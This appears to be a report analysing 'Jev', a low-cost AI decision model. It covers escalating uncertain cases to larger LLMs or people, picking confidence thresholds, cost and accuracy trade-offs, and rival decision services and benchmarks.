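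Using people as the second judge costs far more. At a threshold of 0.9, Jev kept only 37.6% of the texts on the median task, so people would have to label the other 62.4%. That comes to $31.24 per 1,000 texts at five cents per label, or about $625 at $1 per label. Ibrahim and Zaki put the resulting accuracy at 94.4%, but assumed people always choose the right label. Trained annotators often disagree about politeness and ideology, so the real accuracy would probably be lower.

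Confidence can fail to identify the cases that need escalating. In one task, Jev had to judge how strongly a reply in a peer-support conversation explored the other person's feelings: strongly, weakly or not at all. Each level was correct for a third of the 498 replies, but Jev chose "not at all" for 422 of them. Its confidence was at least 0.9 for 78% of the replies, so a program with a threshold of 0.9 would have escalated only the other 22%. Jev was right on just 38.3% of the replies that were not escalated, barely better than guessing.

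Escalating all of them to Gemini wouldn't have helped much either. It made the same kind of mistake and got 36.7% right, slightly less than Jev's 37.1%. The question or its labels may be the problem, since no model in the study did well. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking Jev's confidence on a small labelled sample for each new concept.

### Judging AI answers

AI developers often use one model to judge the work of another, for example by choosing the better of two answers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra on this task. On 1,500 pairs from a test of mostly ordinary questions, both models chose the right answer 92.5% of the time. On 350 harder pairs, GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1% and Jev scored 78.6%.

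Jev does well on questions it can answer by reading, such as whether a reply is rude or contradicts a source. It falls behind GPT-6 when it has to work the answer out. It scored 68.4% on logic puzzles to GPT-6's 95.9%, and trailed by 14.3 points in mathematics and 12.9 in code. Wrong answer keys don't explain the gap. A member of the research team reviewed 69 of the hard pairs on which the two models disagreed, without knowing which model had given which verdict, and sided with GPT-6 on 57, sided with Jev on one, and couldn't decide on the other 11.

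Jev's probabilities were a fairly good guide to which cases it should escalate. Over 4,850 judgments, which also included checks of facts against a source, Jev gave its verdict a probability of at least 90% in 3,744 cases. It was right on 94.7% of those, and GPT-6 was right on 94.4%. On the other 1,106, Jev was right on 67.7% and GPT-6 on 75.0%. By the accuracy formula, keeping Jev's confident verdicts and escalating the rest to GPT-6 should be about 0.2 points more accurate than using GPT-6 alone, and the researchers found the same gain.

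They then ran three tests with thresholds chosen in advance. Jev judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and the program averaged the probabilities.

| Test | Pairs | Both together | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, mostly ordinary pairs | 1,610 | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| Live run, just over half hard pairs | 510 | 92.5% | 93.1% | 46.5% | 57.2% |
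| Live run on two new sets of hard pairs | 570 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

In the live run with 510 pairs, the program escalated less than half of them, but the run cost 57.2% of GPT-6's fee for judging them all. Jev's own fee was too small to explain the difference. GPT-6's fee includes its reasoning, and hard pairs require more of it. In the simulation, the program escalated 24.8% of the ordinary pairs and 64.8% of the hard ones, and judging by the fees, a hard pair cost almost three times as much as an ordinary one. A company that puts the average LLM fee into the cost formula will therefore underestimate its bill. For the simulation, it would have estimated about a third of GPT-6's full fee, but the actual figure was 41%.

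In the live run, the median pair took 0.27 seconds with the two-model system, compared with 2.10 seconds with GPT-6 alone. But an escalated pair took a median of 2.50 seconds because it had to go through both models, and the slowest 5% of pairs took over four seconds with either system.

In the test on new material, Jev alone scored only 76.1%, so the program passed nearly three-quarters of the pairs to GPT-6. This preserved GPT-6's accuracy but saved only a quarter of the fee.

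### Choosing a threshold for escalation

That test kept its accuracy because the researchers chose the thresholds cautiously. They ran both models on 100 labelled pairs from each new set and gave every pair a value d. It was 1 if the combination was right and GPT-6 alone was wrong, −1 if the reverse was true, and 0 otherwise. A threshold was acceptable only if a pessimistic estimate of the average stayed above a loss of two points:

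average of d − 1.645 × s ÷ √n ≥ −0.02

Here s is the standard deviation of d, and n is the number of labelled pairs. On one of the new sets, a threshold of 0.9 lost two of the 100 pairs and gained none. The average of d was exactly −0.02, but s was about 0.14, so the pessimistic estimate was −0.02 − 1.645 × 0.014 = −0.043. The researchers rejected 0.9 and used 0.95, which had lost no pairs.

A simpler rule, based only on the average, would have accepted 0.9. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tested both rules on thousands of random samples. The simpler rule lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of them, while the cautious rule, given roughly 100 labels, did so in about 5%.

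The sample also has to include enough hard cases. In another simulation, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the second model, the researchers applied the simple rule to 96 pairs, only 32 of which were hard. This gave a threshold of 0.7, and the combination scored 4.8 points below GPT-5.6 on the hard pairs in the main test.

GPT-5.6 was nevertheless the better choice of second model. It was right on 91.1% of the 4,850 judgments, compared with 90.0% for GPT-6, and cost half as much. With a threshold of 0.9, Jev and GPT-5.6 together scored 91.2% for $1.30 per 1,000 judgments, while GPT-6 alone cost $7.60. About half of that saving comes from replacing GPT-6 with GPT-5.6, which a company could do without Jev.

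### Confident mistakes and shared mistakes

Escalation can't correct mistakes that Jev makes with high confidence, because those cases aren't passed on. Polished writing causes some of these mistakes. When the wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one, Jev scored 76.6% and GPT-6 scored 90.1%. Jev gave a probability between 90% and 95% in 151 of these cases and was wrong in 26. When the two answers had the same style, it was wrong in seven of 136 cases in the same probability range. A developer who uses Jev to choose training examples could therefore reward long, well-formatted wrong answers.

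Even if the program escalated a confident mistake, the second model might repeat it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports that three inexpensive LLMs repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch's test of Jev as a grader. Combining Jev with one of these LLMs saved money but was barely more accurate than the best single judge, even though Rao and Callison-Burch had used the correct answers to pick the thresholds, an advantage no company would have.

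When both models would give the same wrong answer, the combination does no worse than the stronger model alone, but these shared mistakes limit how much better it can get. Measuring only how often the two models agree, much as TypeSafe's workflow tests did, can't reveal these mistakes, so people have to check a sample of answers that includes some on which the models agree.

The overlap between the two models' mistakes varies by task. On the 350 hard pairs, Jev made 75 mistakes and GPT-6 got 60 of those pairs right, so escalation could correct most of Jev's mistakes. By contrast, Jev gave a probability of 100% to 2,332 of the 4,850 judgments, and the models were both right or both wrong on all but two of those.

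Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the answer key. In a sample of fact-checking questions, the reviewer looked at 26 that both models had supposedly got wrong. On 24 of them, the source didn't support the official answer. When two models confidently agree on an answer that differs from the key, there is good reason to check the key.

On some tasks, a stronger model does little better than Jev. When the two had to decide whether a general AI response contained false information, with no source to compare it with, Jev was right 53.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 was right 56.0% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time, yet Jev gave its answers an average probability of 91%, and GPT-5.4 gave its answers 96%. A person with reliable sources could do better, but Jev's confidence wouldn't help the program decide which responses to send to that person.

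### A cheap language model in Jev's place

Tang and Zheng argue that a system that escalates from Jev to a stronger model should be compared with one that starts with a cheap LLM. *JEV-as-a-Judge* made this comparison by replacing Jev with other models and keeping GPT-6 as the second judge. With GPT-4.1 mini as the first judge, accuracy stayed within a point of GPT-6's, but the combination cost 62% as much as GPT-6 on ordinary pairs and 98% as much on hard ones, compared with 27% and 67% with Jev. Gemini 3 Flash was cheaper than Jev but lost 4.4 points of accuracy on the hard pairs. Jev's advantage therefore came from its confidence as well as its price.

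Cheap LLMs had a better chance in the social-science study, where Ibrahim and Zaki asked them to state their confidence and then corrected it with a temperature fitted on the three pilot tasks. This cut the median calibration error from 0.312 to 0.060 for Llama 4 Scout, an inexpensive open model, and from 0.157 to 0.121 for Jev. But a program keeps the answers a model is most confident about, and a temperature doesn't change how the answers rank. Averaged over every possible share of answers kept, Scout's accuracy was 61.9% on the median task and Jev's was 77.5%, so Jev would still be the better first stage despite its larger calibration error.

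The case for Jev is weaker in AI agents. Suppose an agent has to look up order 4821. Jev can choose the lookup tool, but unless ordinary code can supply the order number, an LLM has to write it. A cheap LLM can do both in one call. If most steps need text, the program calls an LLM for most of them anyway, and Jev's fee is an extra cost.

*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) tested an agent in which Jev chooses a tool or decides whether to continue. A strong LLM takes over when Jev's confidence is low or the agent needs to write something. On outside benchmarks, a cheap LLM that decided when to call the strong one remained competitive, particularly where it already chose tools very accurately. The paper concludes that Jev's advantage depends on whether a task contains decisions that the agent can usefully separate from writing.

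*Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) reversed the roles by having a smaller model, either Jev or Claude Haiku 5.5, supervise the agent. The agent was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a reasoning model, which did the work by running computer commands. The program consulted the supervisor every ten steps, after two failures in a row, or when the agent repeated itself. The paper found that using a decision model as the supervisor raised the agent's cost without improving its success rate.

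Jev's fee can explain very little of that increase. The program could consult the supervisor at most 30 times per task, with up to 24,000 characters of information each time. That maximum is about 180,000 tokens, which cost less than one cent at Jev's list price, while the spending limit for a task was $1. Any large increase must have come from extra work by the reasoning model. In an agent, a decision can lead to expensive further steps, which the simple cost formula leaves out.

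### When escalation pays

Escalation saves money when Jev's fee plus the cost of any extra mistakes is less than the second judge would have charged for the cases Jev keeps. For a company choosing between Jev and an LLM, the mistakes usually matter more than the fees. GPT-6 cost $12.18 per 1,000 judgments in the timing test in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, so the company saves about $12 for every 1,000 cases that Jev keeps instead of sending to GPT-6. One extra $20 mistake, like the wrong refund in the shop example, would more than cancel that saving.

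Jev can make many more mistakes and still save money when the alternative is a person rather than an LLM. If a person costs $1 per check, Jev saves $1,000 by keeping 1,000 cases, enough to cover 50 extra mistakes at $20 each. Passing only uncertain cases to staff is therefore worthwhile even if Jev is noticeably less accurate than they are, provided that no single mistake is very expensive. Passing them to an LLM makes sense mainly when mistakes are cheap, as in sorting large amounts of training data, or when tests show that Jev is as accurate as the LLM on the cases it keeps.

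The company must also recover the cost of those tests, which would be $100 if it paid $1 each for 100 labelled examples. On the new hard pairs, escalation cut the fee from $16.60 to $12.50 per 1,000, so the company would need about 24,000 pairs to recover the $100. If Jev could handle half of the messages that staff now check at $1 each, the company would recover it after 200 messages.

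## Competing decision services from OpenAI, Amazon, Cloudflare and Microsoft

Within four weeks of Jev's release, Amazon, Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft had launched competitors. Le Fil IA's *20 alternatives à Jev* (2026), a French round-up from 17 October, counted at least 20 alternatives, including some from independent developers. The four large companies are a particular threat to TypeSafe because many businesses already buy computing from them.

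Amazon released Strands Decider 2B as open-source software on 1 October. The model has about two billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own hardware. Amazon charges nothing per token, but users have to pay for the hardware. If a suitable graphics card rents for 50 cents an hour, it has to process about 12 million tokens an hour, or more than three 1,000-token requests a second, to be cheaper than Jev. A shop with a million messages of that length a month would pay $42 to use Jev or about $365 to rent the card. Strands Decider therefore suits companies that have very heavy traffic or data they can't send to a supplier.

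The other three companies run their models for customers. These were their prices in October:

| Model | Starting model | Input | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clef-flash (Cloudflare) | 9 billion parameters | Text, images | $0.038 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Qwen3.5-9B | Text | $0.042 |
| Decisions API (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Luna | Text, images | $0.10 |
| Clef-omni (Cloudflare) | 30 billion parameters | Text, images, audio, video | $0.15 |
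| Clef (Cloudflare) | Qwen3.8-27B | Text, images | $0.24 |

### Cloudflare's Clef models

Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network for delivering websites, announced Clef and the smaller Clef-flash on 1 October. Both take up to four images and 64 questions per request. Cloudflare published the weights under a licence that allows commercial use, so customers can also run the models themselves. Both models use Jev's request format, so a developer can switch from Jev by changing the address and the model name.

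Clef-flash originally cost $0.090 per million tokens, more than twice Jev's price. Within about two weeks, Cloudflare cut the price to $0.038, announcing the change and a third model in *Clef-omni adds audio and video input*. In exchange, it reduced the maximum input for hosted Clef-flash from 64,000 tokens to 24,000, which it said would affect 0.24% of requests.

Cloudflare reports that a Clef model beat Jev and other open models on seven of ten benchmarks. On the Banking77 bank queries, Clef's macro-F1 was 94.2 and Jev's was 79.7. Jev's score seems fair because the Bonn researchers also got 79.7%. But they got only 77.4% from Qwen3.8-27B, the model that Cloudflare started from. Training added about 17 points, and the simplest explanation is that it included similar bank queries. Clef's lead over Jev would probably be smaller for a business with its own categories.

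Other results suggest that Clef's strengths are uneven. Clef-flash scored 90.9 on Banking77 but only 66.8 on CLINC150, a similar test with 151 options, where Jev scored 89.3. On GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, Le Fil IA reports 78.3 for Jev and 48.0 for Clef. Jev may have an unfair advantage on public exam questions, as its MMLU results suggested, but the gap is very large.

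Clef also beat Jev in three of TypeSafe's four workflow tests. Those tests measure agreement with two LLMs, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that Clef was right more often.

Clef's speed depends on the length of the input. Over 43 benchmark runs, Cloudflare measured median times of 209 milliseconds for Clef, 39 for Clef-flash and 524 for Jev. After later improvements, Clef still took 1.6 seconds on inputs of about 16,000 tokens. Jev took 0.42 seconds on requests of that length in Li, Wang and colleagues' test, though the two tests were run from different places and networks.

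### OpenAI's Decisions API

OpenAI launched its Decisions API, which programs call much as they call Jev, in public beta on 6 October. An OpenAI employee said that Jev had inspired it. The service uses GPT-6 Luna, which Shao noted was already in OpenAI's range. OpenAI did not train the model further for the service. According to Le Fil IA, OpenAI published no benchmarks with the launch.

At $0.10 per million input tokens, the list price is 2.4 times Jev's, so a million requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100 instead of $42. The list price is still half the lowest LLM price in TypeSafe's launch comparison, before counting any charge for the LLM's reply.

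OpenAI needed only three weeks to offer a general model through this kind of interface, so the interface gives TypeSafe little protection from competitors. The Decisions API also removes one reason for choosing Jev, which was that developers often couldn't get token scores from leading LLMs.

The speed of the launch is not evidence of how GPT-6 Luna compares with Jev in the accuracy of its answers or the calibration of its probabilities. Even if two services return probabilities in the same field, answers given 0.95 by one may be correct more often than answers given 0.95 by the other.

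### Microsoft-Decision-1

Microsoft released Microsoft-Decision-1 on 9 October through its own cloud and through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. Microsoft charges the same prices as TypeSafe, with free output. It trained the model from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B but, unlike Cloudflare, hasn't released the weights. It plans to rebuild the service on its own MAI models and on OpenAI's, according to *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026).

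PyTorchKR's *Microsoft, Jev 호환 API의 결정 모델 Microsoft-Decision-1 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of Microsoft's documents, reports that requests to Microsoft's model have the same fields as Jev's, including the name "noul". But the documents don't mention Jev's `confidence` field, so a program that relies on it might break. Input is limited to 32,768 tokens.

Microsoft tested Decision-1 on 36 benchmarks of its own choosing, with 147,137 questions that it had kept out of training. Decision-1 averaged 83.5% and Jev 82.3%, a gap small enough that a different choice of benchmarks could reverse it. Decision-1 ranked first in accuracy, ahead of several open models including Strands Decider, but third in calibration. Microsoft added Jev after first publishing the comparison.

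On 18 November, *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations* (Kim and Qardahji, 2026) described using the model to decide whether an AI system's responses were good enough, and compared it with 12 LLMs on the same labelled checks. Decision-1 took a median of 0.59 seconds and cost $0.12 per 1,000 checks, while the LLMs took 2.1 to 9.0 seconds and cost $0.70 to $34.39. With a threshold of 0.5, Decision-1 passed 79% of good responses and caught 69% of bad ones. Four of OpenAI's models passed about as many good responses and caught 75% to 78% of bad ones.

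Kim and Qardahji warn that Decision-1's probability isn't the chance that its verdict is right. With the default threshold of 0.75, verdicts within 0.15 of the threshold were right only 51% of the time. This looks worse than it is. If the model gives a response a 70% chance of being good, a threshold of 0.75 makes the verdict "fail", and even a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong about 70% of those. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.90, a perfectly calibrated model would be right on 57.5%:

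½ × 32.5% + ½ × 82.5% = 57.5%

Verdicts further from the threshold were right only 74% of the time. This is more worrying because many of them presumably had probabilities near 0 or 1, where a well-calibrated model would rarely be wrong.

Microsoft calls the service a public preview in its post, although PyTorchKR had described the October release as generally available. OpenAI's service also started as a beta. Businesses often avoid relying on previews for important work.

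### Sorting search results

The consulting site hev mind tested Jev, Clef, OpenAI's service and a model from the search company Perplexity on the same 923 search queries about science, nutrition and finance. For each query, each model ranked 30 documents by relevance, after a simple keyword formula called BM25 had selected them. The site scored the rankings with nDCG@10, which is 1 when the best documents fill the top ten places in the right order.

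A developer can set this task in three ways: one request per document, one request with 30 yes/no questions, or one Choice among all 30 documents. hev mind's *OpenAI makes four* (2026) gives the results, with the cost of 1,000 queries in brackets:

| Model | One request per document | 30 yes/no questions | One Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.502 ($0.87) | 0.501 ($0.54) | – |
| Perplexity | 0.490 ($0.57) | 0.500 ($11.59) | 0.501 ($0.40) |
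| Clef-flash | 0.498 ($1.39) | 0.283 ($0.55) | 0.329 ($0.25) |
| Clef | 0.494 ($3.69) | – | – |
| OpenAI | 0.441 ($1.58) | 0.450 ($1.55) | 0.472 ($0.92) |

*The original BM25 order scored 0.404.*

OpenAI's best result was about three points behind Jev's, and the difference was statistically clear on all three subjects. The site hadn't tuned the wording for OpenAI's model, and doing so might have improved its results. The Decisions API also gained little over an ordinary LLM. On the science queries, it only tied with GPT-5.6 Luna, an older OpenAI model that ranked the documents in the usual way.

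Clef-flash did nearly as well as Jev with one document per request, but worse than the BM25 order when it received all 30 at once. A developer who moved a 30-question request from Jev to Clef-flash, which accepts the same format, would therefore have gotten worse search results than by using no model. Cloudflare has reduced its price since the test, which would lower the $1.39 in the table to about $0.59.

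The speed results on this task also differ from Cloudflare's benchmarks. In a side-by-side run with 30 questions per request, Jev took a median of 192 milliseconds and Clef-flash took 530, according to hev mind's *Jev has company* (2026).

Using one service's threshold with another caused the most serious failure. With Jev, a program could discard every document with a probability below 0.1 and lose almost no relevant ones. When hev mind applied the same threshold to OpenAI's answers to the 30 yes/no questions on science, the program kept only 5.7% of the documents and lost 26% of the relevant ones.

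OpenAI's probabilities in that case had a Brier score of 0.026 (lower is better). But if one document in 30 is relevant, a model that gave every document a probability of 1/30 would score 0.032 without telling any of them apart. When the right answer is nearly always "no", the average error can be low even if the model makes mistakes that matter.

### JevBench

JevBench, the best-known public ranking of these models, is the work of Benchmark Heaven, a website that compares AI models and their prices. The version described in Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class decision models* (2026) tested 21 systems on 534 decisions, 220 of them hard, sending one request at a time from a server in Germany. It gives each system a score out of 100 for intelligence, calibration, speed and cost, multiplies the four and takes the fourth root. Jev came first on 20 September:

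(90.4 × 82.7 × 83.3 × 52.0)^¼ = 75.4

This method penalizes a low score in any one category. GPT-5.6 Luna scored higher than Jev for intelligence and calibration but came 11th because it cost six times as much. Without cost, the geometric mean of the other three scores would be 85.4 for Jev, 88.0 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 87.5 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The ranking therefore suits a buyer who cares about price as much as accuracy, while the separate scores are more useful to a buyer whose mistakes would be expensive.

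The cost score can also change when the model doesn't. The service classifier.dev, which runs Jev, scored 84.8, mostly because Benchmark Heaven priced it as a $20 monthly subscription used to its limit. Benchmark Heaven left the service out of the ranking to avoid listing Jev twice.

By 5 October, Jev had slipped to third with 72.1, behind Cygnet and Winnow-12B, according to PyTorchKR's summary that day. On 10 October, a ranking of 14 hosted models with costs and response times in Jev's range included two of the large rivals. Jev had a "Capability" score of 77.1, OpenAI 73.5 and Microsoft 70.8. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier totals. The result is the reverse of Microsoft's own, but both independent tests put OpenAI slightly behind Jev.

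Jev also competes with older tools that do only one job, such as guardrails, which stop unsafe text from entering or leaving an AI system. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), published by the software company Red Hat on 2 October, compares Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety performance, cost and response time. Red Hat has an interest in the result, and the comparison came too early to include OpenAI's or Microsoft's services. Buyers considering Jev as a guardrail have reason to check the threshold closely, because Jev missed many prompt injections at 0.5 in the Bonn test.

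### Reasons to switch or stay

By December, no customer appears to have said publicly that it had left Jev for one of these services, or that it had tried them and stayed with Jev. Some users were comparing Jev with its competitors, however. In *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)*, Zinner (2026) describes signing up for Jev after the launch and, by 18 October, testing it against models from Microsoft, Cloudflare and Perplexity on stories from a newsletter's news queue.

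Other software companies were also making decision models easier to access. Kerner (2026), in *Decision models like Jev handle what SQL rules cannot*, reports that Databricks, Snowflake, MotherDuck and Astronomer, which all make tools for handling company data, had published support or instructions by 19 October. On 26 November, Spring (2026) announced support for decision models in version 2.1 of Spring AI, its toolkit for adding AI to Java programs. Such support helps TypeSafe find customers but also makes it easier for them to leave.

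Jev's customers have little reason to switch on price alone. Clef-flash is $4 cheaper than Jev per billion tokens, so a customer that paid $100 to label 100 messages and set new thresholds would need to send 25 million requests of 1,000 tokens each to recover the money. A customer is more likely to switch because it needs to judge audio or video, wants to run the model itself, or already has a contract with Microsoft and wants to avoid a legal review of another supplier.
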